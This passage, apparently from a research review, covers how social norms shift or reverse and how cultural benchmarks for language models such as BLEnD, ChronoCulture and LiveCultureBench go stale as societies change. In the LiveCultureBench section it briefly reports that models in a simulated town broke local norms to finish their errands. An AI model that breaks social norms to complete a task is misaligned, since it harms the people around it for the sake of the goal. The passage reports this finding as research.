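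Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, produced tipping points in the laboratory. They recruited ten online groups of 20 people and paid them to agree on a name for something, such as a face in a photograph. Participants met one partner at a time and never saw the whole group. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates of the researchers began to insist on a different one, whatever their partners said. Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change* puts the threshold at 25% of the group. Centola reports in Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change* that minorities of 17%, 19% and 21% had no substantial effect, but at 25% the rest of the group quickly adopted the new name.

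Theory predicts that the threshold will vary with the setting, so 25% is not a general rule. The participants had no attachment to the old name, had not learned it from their parents, and faced no organised defence of it. In the village, where lost standing was worth up to five months' income, more than 60% of the other families had to stop before one more would gain by joining them. Halving that maximum penalty to two and a half months' income would cut the required share to just over 20%.

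In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) tested this kind of reasoning without planting any activists. They gradually changed participants' preferences so that a group would eventually do better under a new norm, but anyone who departed from what the others were doing paid a cost. A threshold model correctly predicted whether a group would abandon the old norm in 96% of cases. Many groups kept the old norm long after it had begun to harm them, but most switched when the experimenters helped them reach a common understanding of what they would gain.

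Slow and sudden change can also be two stages of the same process. Inglehart, Ponarin and Inglehart (2017), in *Cultural Change, Slow and Fast*, argue that this happened to norms about gender equality and sexuality in rich countries. Cohort replacement raised tolerance gradually for decades. Then people began to see tolerance as normal, and the pressure to conform, which had slowed the change, began to speed it up. If they are right, a norm that has long changed slowly could still change quickly in the next decade.

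### Manners at work, on the bus and at funerals

Most norms concern smaller things than nationally debated issues such as gay rights and women's employment. Big surveys seldom ask about these everyday norms, such as whether someone may eat on a bus. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson et al., 2025) reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, conducted in 2023 and 2024. Participants rated 15 behaviours in ten situations, 150 norms in all, on a six-point scale from extremely inappropriate to extremely appropriate. Another team had asked about 12 of those behaviours in the same ten situations between 2000 and 2003, so the study could measure twenty years of change. The table gives the average shift for nine of the behaviours in the 22 societies of the main comparison.

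| Behaviour | Change in rating | Societies where the rating rose |
|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 100% |
| Listening to music on headphones | +0.48 | 95% |
| Eating | +0.28 | 86% |
| Reading a newspaper | +0.20 | 91% |
| Cursing | +0.09 | 59% |
| Kissing on the mouth | −0.07 | 36% |
| Laughing out loud | −0.19 | 41% |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 14% |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 18% |

The title of the study is accurate but makes the change sound larger than it was. Overall, norms grew more permissive by about 0.03 points on the six-point scale. People in 2023 mostly considered the same things rude as people did in 2001, and Eriksson and colleagues write that there has been little change. The shifts that did occur were very similar across societies.

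To explain these changes, the researchers asked participants what someone who disapproved of each behaviour would object to. Norms had become stricter for the behaviours that people most often called inconsiderate, as the researchers had predicted. Norms had also become stricter for the most vulgar behaviours, although the researchers had predicted the opposite, on the theory that purity matters less to people as societies become more individualistic. They suggest that people may now see vulgarity as a way of offending others and judge it as a kind of harm. Cursing doesn't fit this explanation well, since its average rating rose slightly.

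More than half of the participants were students and their average age was 27, so the samples don't represent their countries, though the researchers adjusted for age and gender. The study compared only two dates, so it can't show whether the changes came steadily or all at once.

Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova (2023), in *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States*, asked 555 Americans to rate 37 behaviours in 15 situations, from a classroom to a football game. Students had rated 14 of the behaviours in a study published in 1974. Most of these 14 had become somewhat less acceptable over the fifty years, with the largest drops for fighting and arguing. In general, ratings fell most for behaviours that are loud, aggressive or take up space. Whether a behaviour was pleasant for the person doing it made no difference to how its rating changed.

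The three researchers call their explanation moral argument theory. They argue that people are more likely to change their minds when they hear that a behaviour harms others or treats them unfairly than when they hear that it breaks with tradition. Each conversation has a small effect, but people who change their minds mostly do so in the same direction, so the norm shifts that way over decades. The evidence from everyday manners is thin, since it rests on 14 behaviours and the raters of the 1970s were all students. In the 2023 sample, however, old and young, and liberals and conservatives, ranked the behaviours almost identically, which makes it less likely that the change of raters produced the pattern.

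The American comparison found that manners had mostly become stricter, while the global one found that they had become slightly looser. The studies cover different periods and places, but they also used different lists of behaviors. The American list included fighting, shouting and belching, while the global list included headphones and newspapers. Whether norms in general are loosening depends a good deal on which norms are counted.

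### Countries moving apart

Societies have grown further apart on many moral questions, though they have moved together on manners. The same 40 questions about values appeared in all seven waves of the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2022. Among the 76 countries that took part more than once, national averages spread further apart on 27 of the 40. The spread more than doubled on whether homosexuality is justifiable and grew by 42% on whether children should learn obedience.

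In each country's first survey, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest surveys, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did. On the questions where countries diverged most, the gap widened because average answers became steadily more liberal in Europe, Oceania and the Americas and hardly changed in Asia and Africa. Neighbouring countries, however, grew more alike. Most of the global divergence had happened by the survey's fifth wave, in the late 2000s, and the gaps have stayed roughly the same since.

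Average income in both Canada and Hong Kong roughly doubled between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to $50,000. On a scale where 0 means that homosexuality is never justifiable and 1 that it always is, Canada's average rose from 0.49 to 0.74 and Hong Kong's from 0.29 to 0.44. Both moved in the direction Inglehart expected, but the gap between them grew by half. That is a problem for a simple reading of his theory, in which growing wealth should affect every country in the same way. A defender of the theory could answer that security changes people's values only if they have it in childhood, so places that became rich recently still have most of their change ahead of them. Surveys in the 2030s and 2040s will test that. For now, the trend in one rich country is an unreliable guide to the trend in another.

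### A documented reversal

American support for same-sex marriage, the standard example of rapid change in one direction, has recently declined. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that the share of Americans in favour rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022. It stayed there in 2023, then fell to 69% in 2024 and 65% in May 2026. Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux (2026), who covered the poll for the Associated Press, write that national support has flattened while support among Republicans continues to decline.

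Support for same-sex marriage fell mostly among Republicans, from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026. It fell six points to 67% among independents and stayed at 87% among Democrats. The Republican decline is much too fast for cohort replacement, but it needn't mean that 18% of Republicans changed their minds. Gallup interviews a new sample each year and sorts people by the party they name at the time. If supporters of same-sex marriage stopped calling themselves Republicans, or opponents started to, the Republican figure would fall even if nobody changed their mind about marriage. People do switch parties, and party affiliation was among the political questions with the clearest lasting change in Kiley and Vaisey's panels. But party switching can't explain the fall in the national figure, which includes everyone.

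American disapproval of homosexuality rose slowly from 1973 to a peak around 1990, then fell. Rosenfeld notes that support for legal marijuana rose in the 1970s, fell in the 1980s and then rose again. Average rates of change hide these reversals because a rise and a later fall cancel out.

### What an update has to deal with

Someone keeping a model's cultural knowledge current may find that a norm has stayed the same, drifted slowly, shifted suddenly or reversed.

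Many norms have barely moved. In 1972, 48.9% of Americans thought that a woman too poor to afford more children should be able to have a legal abortion, and in 2016, 43.9% did. Old training text is still a good source for a norm like this, so updating a model's knowledge of it would add little and could introduce errors.

Slow drift is hard to tell from no change. At the median American rate of 0.24 points a year, two surveys of 1,000 people would have to be about 18 years apart before their results differed by more than chance alone often produces. Comparing a new survey wave with the previous one will therefore seldom reveal a typical drift. It shows up only in a long series, or in the gap between younger and older respondents.

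After a sudden shift, such as the one in office work in 2020, everything written before it describes a norm that no longer holds. But some sudden shifts don't last. During 1963, the share of Americans who named civil rights or racial problems as the country's most important issue rose from about 5% to 50%. By 1965 it was back below 20%. An update made at the peak would have recorded a brief surge of attention as a lasting change.

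When a trend reverses, extending it gives a worse forecast than repeating the latest figure. American support for same-sex marriage grew by an average of 1.7 percentage points a year between 1996 and 2022. Extending that trend would have predicted about 78% support in 2026, which is 13 points too high. Repeating the 2022 figure would have been only six points too high.

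## Why a cultural benchmark goes out of date

A benchmark is a set of questions with an answer key, which researchers use to score models. Anyone who updates a model's knowledge of norms needs one to check whether the update worked. But most cultural benchmarks record answers from a single date, while the societies they cover keep changing, so a model that gives the current answer can be marked wrong.

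### From people's answers to an answer key

Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked people in 16 countries and regions 500 questions about everyday life for *BLEnD*. One question was which street food people like to eat. Five annotators from each place gave up to three short answers each. All five Mexicans named tacos. Among the British, kebabs, burgers, and fish and chips got two votes each.

Reviewers from each country merged different wordings of the same answer and counted the votes. In the multiple-choice version, the answer with the most votes is treated as correct, and the wrong options are answers from other countries. The question about what people in Mexico like to eat doesn't name a year, and the sample record in BLEnD's documentation lists how many people gave each answer but not when. The project's ethics approval number is from 2023 and the benchmark came out in June 2024, so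 the votes probably date from 2023 or early 2024, and a model tested in 2030 will still be scored against them.

The wrong options can go out of date too. Myung and colleagues removed any option that resembled an answer from annotators in the country the question was about. If a Korean snack became popular in Britain a few years later, the test could still list it as a wrong answer about Britain.

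Some answers may have been out of date when they were collected. Only one of the 59 annotators for China had lived there all their life, and three of the five for North Korea had spent less than half their lives there. People who have left a country may describe it as it was when they left.

Other benchmarks also leave out dates. CulturalBench consists of questions that people wrote and others independently checked. One asks what people should avoid in Nepalese culture, and the key lists pointing the soles of one's feet towards others as a correct answer. NormAd asks models whether the behaviour in short stories is acceptable in each of 75 countries. Its stories draw on the Cultural Atlas, an online guide to customs and etiquette, so their information predates the benchmark. Survey answers, by contrast, are dated, and ChronoCulture keeps the dates by naming a year in each question.

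| Benchmark | Source of the answers | Date of the answers | Year in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench | People from each region | 2024 or earlier | No |
| BLEnD | Five annotators per question in each place | Probably 2023 to early 2024 | No |
| NormAd | An etiquette guide | 2024 or earlier | No |
| ChronoCulture | National surveys | Varies, such as 1999 and 2022 for Canada | Yes |

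### How an old key distorts the scores

Suppose that 3% of a benchmark's questions get a new true answer each year. After eight years, about 78% of the answer key (0.97⁸) is still correct. A model that answers every question correctly for today would then score about 78%, while a model that gives the answers that were correct when the benchmark was collected would score 100%.

Real models make other mistakes, but an outdated answer key can still rank them in the wrong order. The table shows two invented models answering 100 questions, 22 of which now have different correct answers.

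| | Newer model | Older model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers to the 78 unchanged questions | 70 | 66 |
| Today's answer to the 22 changed questions | 20 | 2 |
| The old answer to the 22 changed questions | 1 | 19 |
| Benchmark score | 71 | 85 |
| Right answers today | 90 | 68 |

The newer model is more accurate on both groups of questions but scores 14 points lower, because the answer key counts the older model's 19 outdated answers as correct. If the newer model were an updated version of the older one, a developer who relied on this test would reject the update.

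### Measuring the problem in factual tests

*When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in five popular benchmarks of factual knowledge. One of them, SelfAware, came out in 2023 with an answer key that lists China as the world's most populous country, although India has since overtaken it. The researchers used a language model to pick out time-sensitive questions, whose answers can be checked and can change. On 18 and 19 July 2025, they searched the web for the current answers. They then put the questions to eight models released in 2023 and 2024.

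For each question, call the key's answer y, the current answer y* and the model's answer ŷ. The study's three measures are:

- Dataset Drift Score = share of questions where y ≠ y*
- Evaluation Misleading Rate = share where ŷ = y* and ŷ ≠ y
- Temporal Alignment Gap = share where ŷ = y*, minus share where ŷ = y

The drift score describes only the benchmark, and is 22% in the invented example. The misleading rate is how often a model loses a mark for a correct answer, which is 20% for the newer model and 2% for the older one. The gap is a model's true accuracy minus its benchmark score. It is +19 points for the newer model (90 − 71) and −17 for the older one.

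| Benchmark | Year | Time-sensitive questions | Drift score among these | Misleading rate, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 9.2–19.9% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 7.6–17.1% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 9.5–24.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 8.1–23.1% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 10.5–22.5% |

These percentages cover only the time-sensitive questions. Across the whole benchmarks, about 7% of TruthfulQA's answers and less than 1% of TriviaQA's were out of date. Outdated answers lowered the overall TruthfulQA score of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model with one of the highest misleading rates, by about 4.5 points.

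The published drift score for BoolQ, 63.78%, can't be right. GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to 77.8% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions. That answer contradicted the key on 17.1% of the questions and agreed with it on 60.7%, so at most 39.3% of the key can be out of date. A closer estimate is possible because BoolQ's answers are all yes or no. When the old and new answers differ, a model must give one or the other, so the drift is the share of questions where it gave the new answer plus the share where it gave the old one. This comes to between 26% and 30%, depending on the model. The published scores for BoolQ and Natural Questions (24.19%) both match, to the second decimal, accuracies that the study reports for Qwen2.5-14B, so both may be copying errors. Without the BoolQ score, there is little sign that older benchmarks had drifted further than newer ones.

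The web searches add some uncertainty, because a wrong search result can make a correct answer key look outdated. People reviewed 105 of the answers found online and judged 89.5% of them accurate.

In the study's results, the ranking of two models reverses when their answers are judged by current facts instead of the answer key. On BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B beat Qwen2.5-14B by 70.0% to 59.1% according to the key, but Qwen2.5-14B won by 63.8% to 57.6% according to current facts. In 28 of the 40 pairings of a model with a benchmark, the model agreed more with current facts than with the key.

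Each BoolQ question also comes with a passage to read. When Jiang and colleagues included these old passages, all eight models agreed more with the answer key than with current facts. GPT-4o-mini went from favouring current facts by 4.4 points to favouring the key by 14.9. Answering from the passage is reasonable in a reading test, but it makes the scores a poor guide to what the models know about the present.

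### Why norms are harder to check

Jiang and colleagues left norms out by excluding questions of opinion and questions whose answers depend on local context, because these have no single answer to look up. Even for facts, Wikipedia supplied only 22% of the current answers, and the rest required wider searches. A web page about what the British like to eat in the street gives one writer's impression, so someone has to ask people again to find out whether the answer has changed.

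Annotators will disagree about the answers to a benchmark's questions. In BLEnD, an average of 3.16 of the five annotators gave the most popular answer to a question. With so few people, a second panel can produce a different answer key by chance. Suppose that 60% of a country would name one snack and 40% another. The first snack wins in a panel of five with probability 0.683, so two separate panels will disagree 43% of the time (2 × 0.683 × 0.317), even if tastes haven't changed. With 101 people in each panel, they would disagree about 4% of the time. If only 3% of answers really change each year, panels of five will produce far more false changes than real ones.

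An answer key can also fail to reflect a real change. If approval of working from home rose from 55% to 90%, the most common answer would stay the same, which is one argument for scoring models on the whole response distribution, as Saha and colleagues recommend. At the median American rate of change, 0.24 percentage points a year, a 60% majority would take more than 40 years to disappear. Answers about lasting attitudes may therefore stay valid for decades, while answers about snacks or office perks may need replacing much sooner, so a single expiry date would not suit a whole benchmark.

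### An objection from anthropology

AlKhamissi and colleagues examined 20 benchmarks and found that most of the prominent ones treat culture either as a list of facts about a country or as attitudes that researchers can add up from survey answers. Neither approach can represent an office worker who accepts a rule in front of the boss and mocks it over lunch. In their view, correcting the answer key every year would not be enough, because each version would still treat a country as having one culture.

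*Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn* (Yadav, Tilton and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case about tests that use pictures. Such tests often require a model to name a dish, but rarely to say who prepares it or whether it has a religious meaning. The paper adds that an image's meaning changes over time as the image circulates.

AlKhamissi and colleagues want benchmarks to treat disagreement as data and accept more than one right answer. That would also help benchmarks stay current, because people often dispute a norm before it changes. BLEnD's multiple-choice key leaves out minority answers, which may be the first sign of a new custom. Its short-answer version accepts any answer that an annotator gave, so it can stay accurate when people shift from one of those answers to another.

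Fixed tests still have a strong practical advantage because their scores stay comparable. If the answer key changes between 2026 and 2028, a higher score in 2028 may reflect the new key rather than a better model. Some gaps in scores are also too large for a few outdated answers to explain. In BLEnD's short-answer test, models averaged 79% on questions in English about the United States and 12% on questions in Amharic about Ethiopia. An old benchmark can therefore still help identify the countries on which models score worst, even when it can no longer test whether their knowledge is current.

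### Ways to keep a test current

The easiest remedy is to put a year in the question. The answer to what the British liked to eat in 2024 won't change, so the answer key stays correct. But a model whose knowledge stops in 2024 can still get full marks on that test. Only questions about later years can distinguish it from a model with more recent knowledge, and those questions need new answers.

Collecting new answers from the same population is expensive. BLEnD required about 40,000 answers, five for each of 500 questions in 16 places, and panels large enough to rule out most chance differences would need many more. The new annotators also have to resemble the old ones. All five of BLEnD's annotators for Azerbaijan were under 30, and five people in their fifties might have answered differently in the same week. Factual benchmarks are easier to update. FreshQA's makers update it regularly,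 taking the latest answers from web searches.

Designers can limit the expense by keeping a constant core of questions and rotating the rest, much as the ISSP repeats two-thirds of a questionnaire. The core allows comparison between years, and the rotating questions can cover customs that didn't exist when the benchmark began. But designers also need to collect new answers to the core questions, because those answers can change. If they choose core questions whose answers rarely change, an outdated model will do well on them.

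Retirement rules specify in advance when a benchmark should drop a question. One rule might drop a question once two successive panels, both large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, have contradicted its key. This stops the test from penalising correct answers, but it also removes the questions that best reveal whether a model is current. In the first invented example, deleting the 22% of questions with outdated keys would leave only questions that both the up-to-date model and the frozen one answer perfectly. Labelling the old answer with its year and adding the new one beside it would be better, because the same question could then test whether a model knows the norm at both dates.

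### A simulated town with fixed norms

*LiveCultureBench* (Pham, Qu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the quiz with a simulated town of 1,000 residents, whose ages, jobs and nationalities follow census data for Melbourne. A language model plays one resident from 7:00 to 22:00, with a list of errands to complete. The other residents, also played by a language model, sometimes encourage it to break a local norm, such as not speaking loudly in a hospital waiting room. In the tests, models would break norms to complete their tasks, which a quiz about the same norms could not have shown.

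Events in the town unfold differently each time, but the norms stay the same. They come from CultureBank, a 2024 dataset built from English-language comments on TikTok and Reddit. Pham and colleagues attach a fixed list of norms to each location and select those that match the resident's nationality. A separate model then checks every action against that list. A newer model would still use norms from 2024 or earlier.

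An outdated norm could do more harm here than in a quiz. At each step of the day, the violation rate is the number of norms the resident breaks divided by the number that apply in that place. If ten norms apply in an office and one is out of date, a resident who follows today's norms perfectly could have a violation rate of 10% at every step spent there. The norms are ordinary sentences, so they would be easy to replace in the software, but someone would first have to find out what people now consider acceptable.

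## Tests of whether models know how societies have changed

A model can describe a country correctly at one date without knowing that people there used to think differently. In September and October 2026, three research teams published tests of what models know about such changes. Each team asked models how people in a given country and period would answer survey questions, then compared the models' estimates with the answers people had given interviewers.

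The largest test is ChronoCulture, for which Saha and colleagues put 10,360 pairs of questions to six models. The questions in each pair differ only in the survey year they name, one early and one recent, such as 2010 and 2020 for France. The pairs cover 72 countries and use 408 survey questions that appeared at least twice in the World Values Survey or the ISSP between 1985 and 2022.

### Asking a model for percentages

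A typical prompt gives the model a statement about the environment and asks what percentage of people in France in 2010 would strongly agree, agree, and so on. Researchers can also get a response distribution by asking the model to answer as one imaginary French person, repeating this a hundred times and counting the answers. Or they can read off the probability that the model assigns to each option as its next word.

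Asking for percentages usually works best. Saha and colleagues chose this method because Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto had found in 2025 that it worked better than the alternatives. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models were also more accurate when they stated percentages than when they answered person by person. The main exceptions were models trained specially on data about human behaviour. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second when it answered person by person and last when it stated percentages. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) argues that ordinary chat models can describe the distribution but fail to produce single answers in the right proportions.

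What a test measures also depends on how it gets answers from the model. According to *Speak vs. Know* (2026), the percentages a model states match how human opinion is distributed, while its next-word probabilities reflect what it would answer itself. Tests that ask for percentages therefore measure a model's cultural knowledge, and a poor score on them doesn't mean the model would act on outdated values.

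### Measuring a change in opinion

Saha and colleagues compare distributions with the normalised Wasserstein distance. It measures how far people would have to move along the answer scale to turn one distribution into the other. The distance is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if everyone moved from one end of the scale to the other. For evenly spaced answer options, the formula is:

W = (|P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + … + |Pₖ₋₁ − Qₖ₋₁|) / (k − 1)

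Here k is the number of options. P₁ is the share of people who chose the first option in one survey, P₂ the share who chose either of the first two, and so on. Q₁, Q₂ and the rest are the corresponding running totals for the other survey. The table shows the calculation for the Bangladeshi question about army rule.

| Army rule is | 1996 | 2018 | Running total, 1996 | Running total, 2018 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
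| Very good | 1.0% | 13.1% | 1.0% | 13.1% | 12.1 |
| Fairly good | 5.8% | 25.9% | 6.8% | 39.0% | 32.2 |
| Fairly bad | 23.1% | 22.2% | 29.9% | 61.2% | 31.3 |
| Very bad | 70.1% | 38.9% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The gaps add up to 75.6 percentage points. Dividing by three, one less than the number of options, gives 25.2 points, or a distance of 0.252. This is equivalent to the average Bangladeshi moving three-quarters of a step towards "very good". But "very bad" was the most common answer in both years, so a test that scored only the most common answer would have shown no change.

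The most common answer can also change when opinion has barely shifted. Between 1987 and 1992, the most common American view of conflict between the unemployed and people with jobs went from "not very strong" to "strong", although the distance between the two years' answers was only 0.024. In ChronoCulture, the most common answer stayed the same in 68.2% of the pairs where opinion had shifted, and changed in 8.5% of the pairs where it was stable.

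*Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) uses both the Wasserstein distance and total variation distance, a simpler measure that ignores the order of the options. If 10% of Bangladeshis switched from "very bad" to "fairly bad", the total variation distance would be 0.10, the same as if they had switched to "very good". The Wasserstein distance would be 0.033 for the first switch and 0.10 for the second.

### Accuracy at both dates

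Before scoring each model, Saha and colleagues excluded the quarter of questions on which its answer was furthest from every survey when no year was specified. This reduces the risk of mistaking a lack of knowledge about the country for a failure to track change. They counted a prediction as accurate if it came within 0.10 of the survey for its year. The table's ranges run from the worst of the six models to the best, and the pair counts include the excluded questions.

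| Change in people's answers | Distance between surveys | Pairs | Accurate for both years | Accurate if the model had reused its undated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Up to 0.03 | 2,607 | 54–80% | 64–88% |
| Moderate | 0.03–0.10 | 5,535 | 44–66% | 48–68% |
| Strong | 0.10–0.20 | 1,828 | 23–37% | 16–25% |
| Very strong | 0.20 or more | 390 | 10–20% | 0% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best in every row, but it was accurate for both years in only a fifth of the pairs with the largest changes. Some of this decline follows from how the test works. A single answer can be within 0.10 of both surveys when they nearly agree, but not when they are 0.252 apart.

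The last column shows how each model would have scored by ignoring the year and giving the same undated answer twice. This would have raised the models' scores on stable and moderate pairs, which make up nearly four-fifths of the benchmark, but lowered them on pairs with larger shifts. The models therefore have some knowledge of how opinion has changed.

That knowledge is seldom enough to tell the two dates apart. Saha and colleagues checked, for every pair with at least a moderate change, which survey each prediction was closer to. The early prediction was closer to the early survey and the recent prediction closer to the recent survey in only 9–15% of these pairs. In 80–87%, both predictions were closer to the same survey, and it was the early survey almost as often as the recent one.

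Models tracked change much better on some subjects than on others. After strong or very strong changes, they were accurate for both years in 40% of the ISSP's pairs about family, but in only 17% of the World Values Survey's pairs about democracy and political engagement. Democracy was among their best subjects when opinion was stable, at 71%, so they did not lack knowledge of politics in general.

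Regions showed the same pattern. On World Values Survey questions where answers had stayed stable, accuracy was between 71% and 73% for Western countries, the Middle East and North Africa, and sub-Saharan Africa. Where answers had changed a lot, it fell to 35% for Western countries, 19% for sub-Saharan Africa, and 16% for both the Middle East and North Africa and South and Southeast Asia. A test with a single date would have missed this gap between regions. The gap was much smaller in the ISSP's data, but those data include few pairs from the Middle East or Africa.

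### How much change, and in which direction

A model can be wrong about both years and still know roughly what changed between them. Saha and colleagues therefore divided the distance between a model's two predictions by the distance between the two surveys. A result of 1 means the model predicted the right amount of change. They also compared the direction of the predicted and actual changes, on a scale from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). The table gives the range of the six models' medians for both measures. The medians exclude pairs where a model gave identical predictions for the two years.

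| Change in people's answers | Identical predictions for both years | Share of the change predicted | Agreement in direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 16–56% | 0.60–0.95 | 0.21–0.50 |
| Strong | 12–46% | 0.38–0.50 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Very strong | 10–33% | 0.26–0.40 | 0.84–0.92 |

When opinion shifted a lot, models that predicted any change usually got the direction right but greatly underestimated the size. On the Bangladeshi question, for example, a model that predicted a 0.30 share of the actual shift would predict 0.076 instead of 0.252.

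In the third column, models seem to miss more of a change the larger it is, partly because the column leaves out the identical predictions. When Saha and colleagues counted those predictions as zero, the median share for Llama-3.3-70B was close to 0.30 in all three rows.

Models also predicted changes that never happened. In 30–36% of the stable pairs, a model's two predictions were more than 0.03 apart. A developer couldn't correct for the underestimates by multiplying every predicted change by three, because that would also triple the false ones.

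On a question about how important religion is in people's lives, Llama-3.3-70B made a different error for each of four countries. It predicted a change in the right direction but too small for the United States, missed a real change in Australia, predicted a change in the wrong direction for India, and predicted too large a change for South Korea.

### Questions with and without a year

Most people who ask a chatbot about a country don't name a year, because they want to know about the present. Saha and colleagues compared the models' answers to questions that named no year with every available survey, including those between the two dates in a pair. The newest survey was the closest match in only 46–48% of cases, and the oldest was closest in 37–38%.

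Llama-3.3-70B's undated answers were closest to the newest survey only slightly more often than chance would produce. Where only two surveys existed, the answer was closer to the newer one 54.6% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. Where there were three or more, the newest was closest 36.3% of the time, against 30.9% for a random choice. But opinion on many of these questions had hardly moved, which made the closest survey largely a matter of luck, so a real preference for recent opinion would be hard to see.

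Naming the year hardly improved accuracy overall. Across all pairs, it made 20–44% of answers more accurate, made a similar share less accurate, and left many unchanged. The exception was the early year in pairs with a very strong change, where naming the year reduced the average error by 0.03 to 0.05 in all six models. Naming the recent year in those pairs changed the average error by 0.005 or less, sometimes for the worse.

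Rephrasing the instructions had a larger effect than either of these. In a check on 300 pairs, Saha and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to imagine either a nationally representative survey or 100 adults, but kept the question the same. Its predictions moved by 0.06 to 0.07 on average. The main patterns held, but one model's estimate for one country and year is too imprecise to show a small change.

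### Movement on a map of values

Daryani and colleagues looked at whole countries rather than single questions. They used the Inglehart–Welzel map, developed by Ronald Inglehart and the political scientist Christian Welzel, which places each country on two axes based on its World Values Survey answers. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religious faith, obedience and national pride, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance, trust and political participation.

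Ten survey questions determine a country's position on the map. For each question, Daryani and colleagues calculated how many standard deviations the country's average was from the average of all respondents. For instance, the overall average on whether homosexuality is justifiable was 3.58 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 3.21, so a country that averaged 6 would score 0.75. A country's position on each axis is an average of such scores. The typical country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map.

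The study covered 40 countries where the survey had been run at least three times between about 1999 and 2023. Four models answered the same ten questions, ten times each, and Daryani and colleagues placed their average answers on the map the same way. When a prompt named neither a country nor a year, the models' answers were 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's latest surveyed position. Naming the country reduced the distance to between 0.15 and 0.24.

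| Model | Distance from latest survey | Average lag | Countries closest to their latest survey | Share of movement captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.153 | 4.5 years | 20 of 36 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.177 | 7.0 years | 13 of 36 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.193 | 6.0 years | 15 of 36 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.238 | 4.7 years | 21 of 36 | 0.68 |

The models placed Iran most accurately, with an average error of 0.09, and Thailand least accurately, at 0.40. South Korea, Japan and Taiwan were also among the five worst. A shortage of text can't easily explain this, since most of these countries' languages are well represented online.

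To measure the lag, Daryani and colleagues asked models about each country without naming a year and found the survey that best matched the answer. They left out four countries whose values had barely changed. For a country last surveyed in 2018, Claude's average lag of seven years would mean its answers reflected values from 2011, fifteen years before the test.

Part of the measured lag may be ordinary inaccuracy. Small random errors would sometimes put a model closer to an older survey than to the latest one, but they could never produce a negative lag, because there are no future surveys to compare it with. Choosing a survey at random would pick the latest one for about 11 of the 36 countries. Claude's 13 is barely above that, while Gemini's 20 and Qwen's 21 are well above it.

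The last column of the table shows how far a model moved a country between its first and last surveys, divided by how far the country actually moved. It covers the ten countries that had moved in a clear direction, such as Germany, Brazil and Thailand. All four models understated these countries' movement, as they did in ChronoCulture. They overstated the movement of the four nearly stable countries, but four countries are too few to establish a pattern.

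The prompts for these comparisons named both the country and the year. Naming the latest survey year did not remove the lag, since it changed each model's average distance from that survey by less than 0.01.

### Why models can match recent surveys and still lag

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025), an earlier study, seems to contradict the lag. It compared models' answers to 75 questions with the fifth, sixth and seventh waves of the World Values Survey, and found that the models were closest to contemporary opinion. Its alignment score is one minus the normalised Wasserstein distance, averaged over the questions. According to Daryani and colleagues, this result covered five countries that the models already matched well.

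Daryani and colleagues also found that, averaged over countries, Claude's undated answers were closest to the latest survey. They were 0.180 units from it, 0.184 from the one before and 0.227 from the one before that. The lag appears only when each country is compared with its own past surveys. Suppose a model's answer for one country is 0.10 from the latest survey and 0.30 from an earlier one, and its answers for two other countries are each 0.20 from the latest and 0.15 from the earlier one. The average distance is smaller for the latest survey (0.17, compared with 0.20), even though the answers for two of the three countries are closer to the earlier one. The two findings can therefore both be correct, but someone asking about a particular country needs the country-by-country comparison.

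An alignment score can also be high for reasons unrelated to a model's knowledge. Liu and colleagues were surprised by how well the model DeepSeek-R1 matched Mongolians' answers, and suggested that it had picked up indirect signals from regional media. *Speak vs. Know* found a simpler explanation for another model's close match with Mongolia. Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly across the options, so a model that hedges by giving every option a similar percentage will match them closely.

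The same could happen over time. If a country's answers became more evenly spread between two waves, a model that hedged would match the newer wave better even with no information about the change. Hedging doesn't explain the results of ChronoCulture, though. Saha and colleagues found that giving every option an equal share would have been accurate for both years in only 8–11% of stable pairs and in no pairs with very strong changes.

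### Timing and reversals

Most of the 40 countries moved towards secular and self-expression values. A model could therefore get the general direction right for most of them by predicting that every country becomes more liberal, without using any information about particular countries. The models got the direction broadly right for at least 83% of the countries.

Daryani and colleagues designed a test that a model can't pass by assuming steady liberalisation. They treated each country's history as a series of steps from one survey to the next, and scored how closely the direction of a model's step matched that of the country's real step over the same years. Then they shuffled the model's steps, so that its step for 2005 to 2012, for example, was compared with the country's real step from 2012 to 2017. A model that assumes steady liberalisation would score about the same after shuffling, while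 one that captures when a country changed should score worse.

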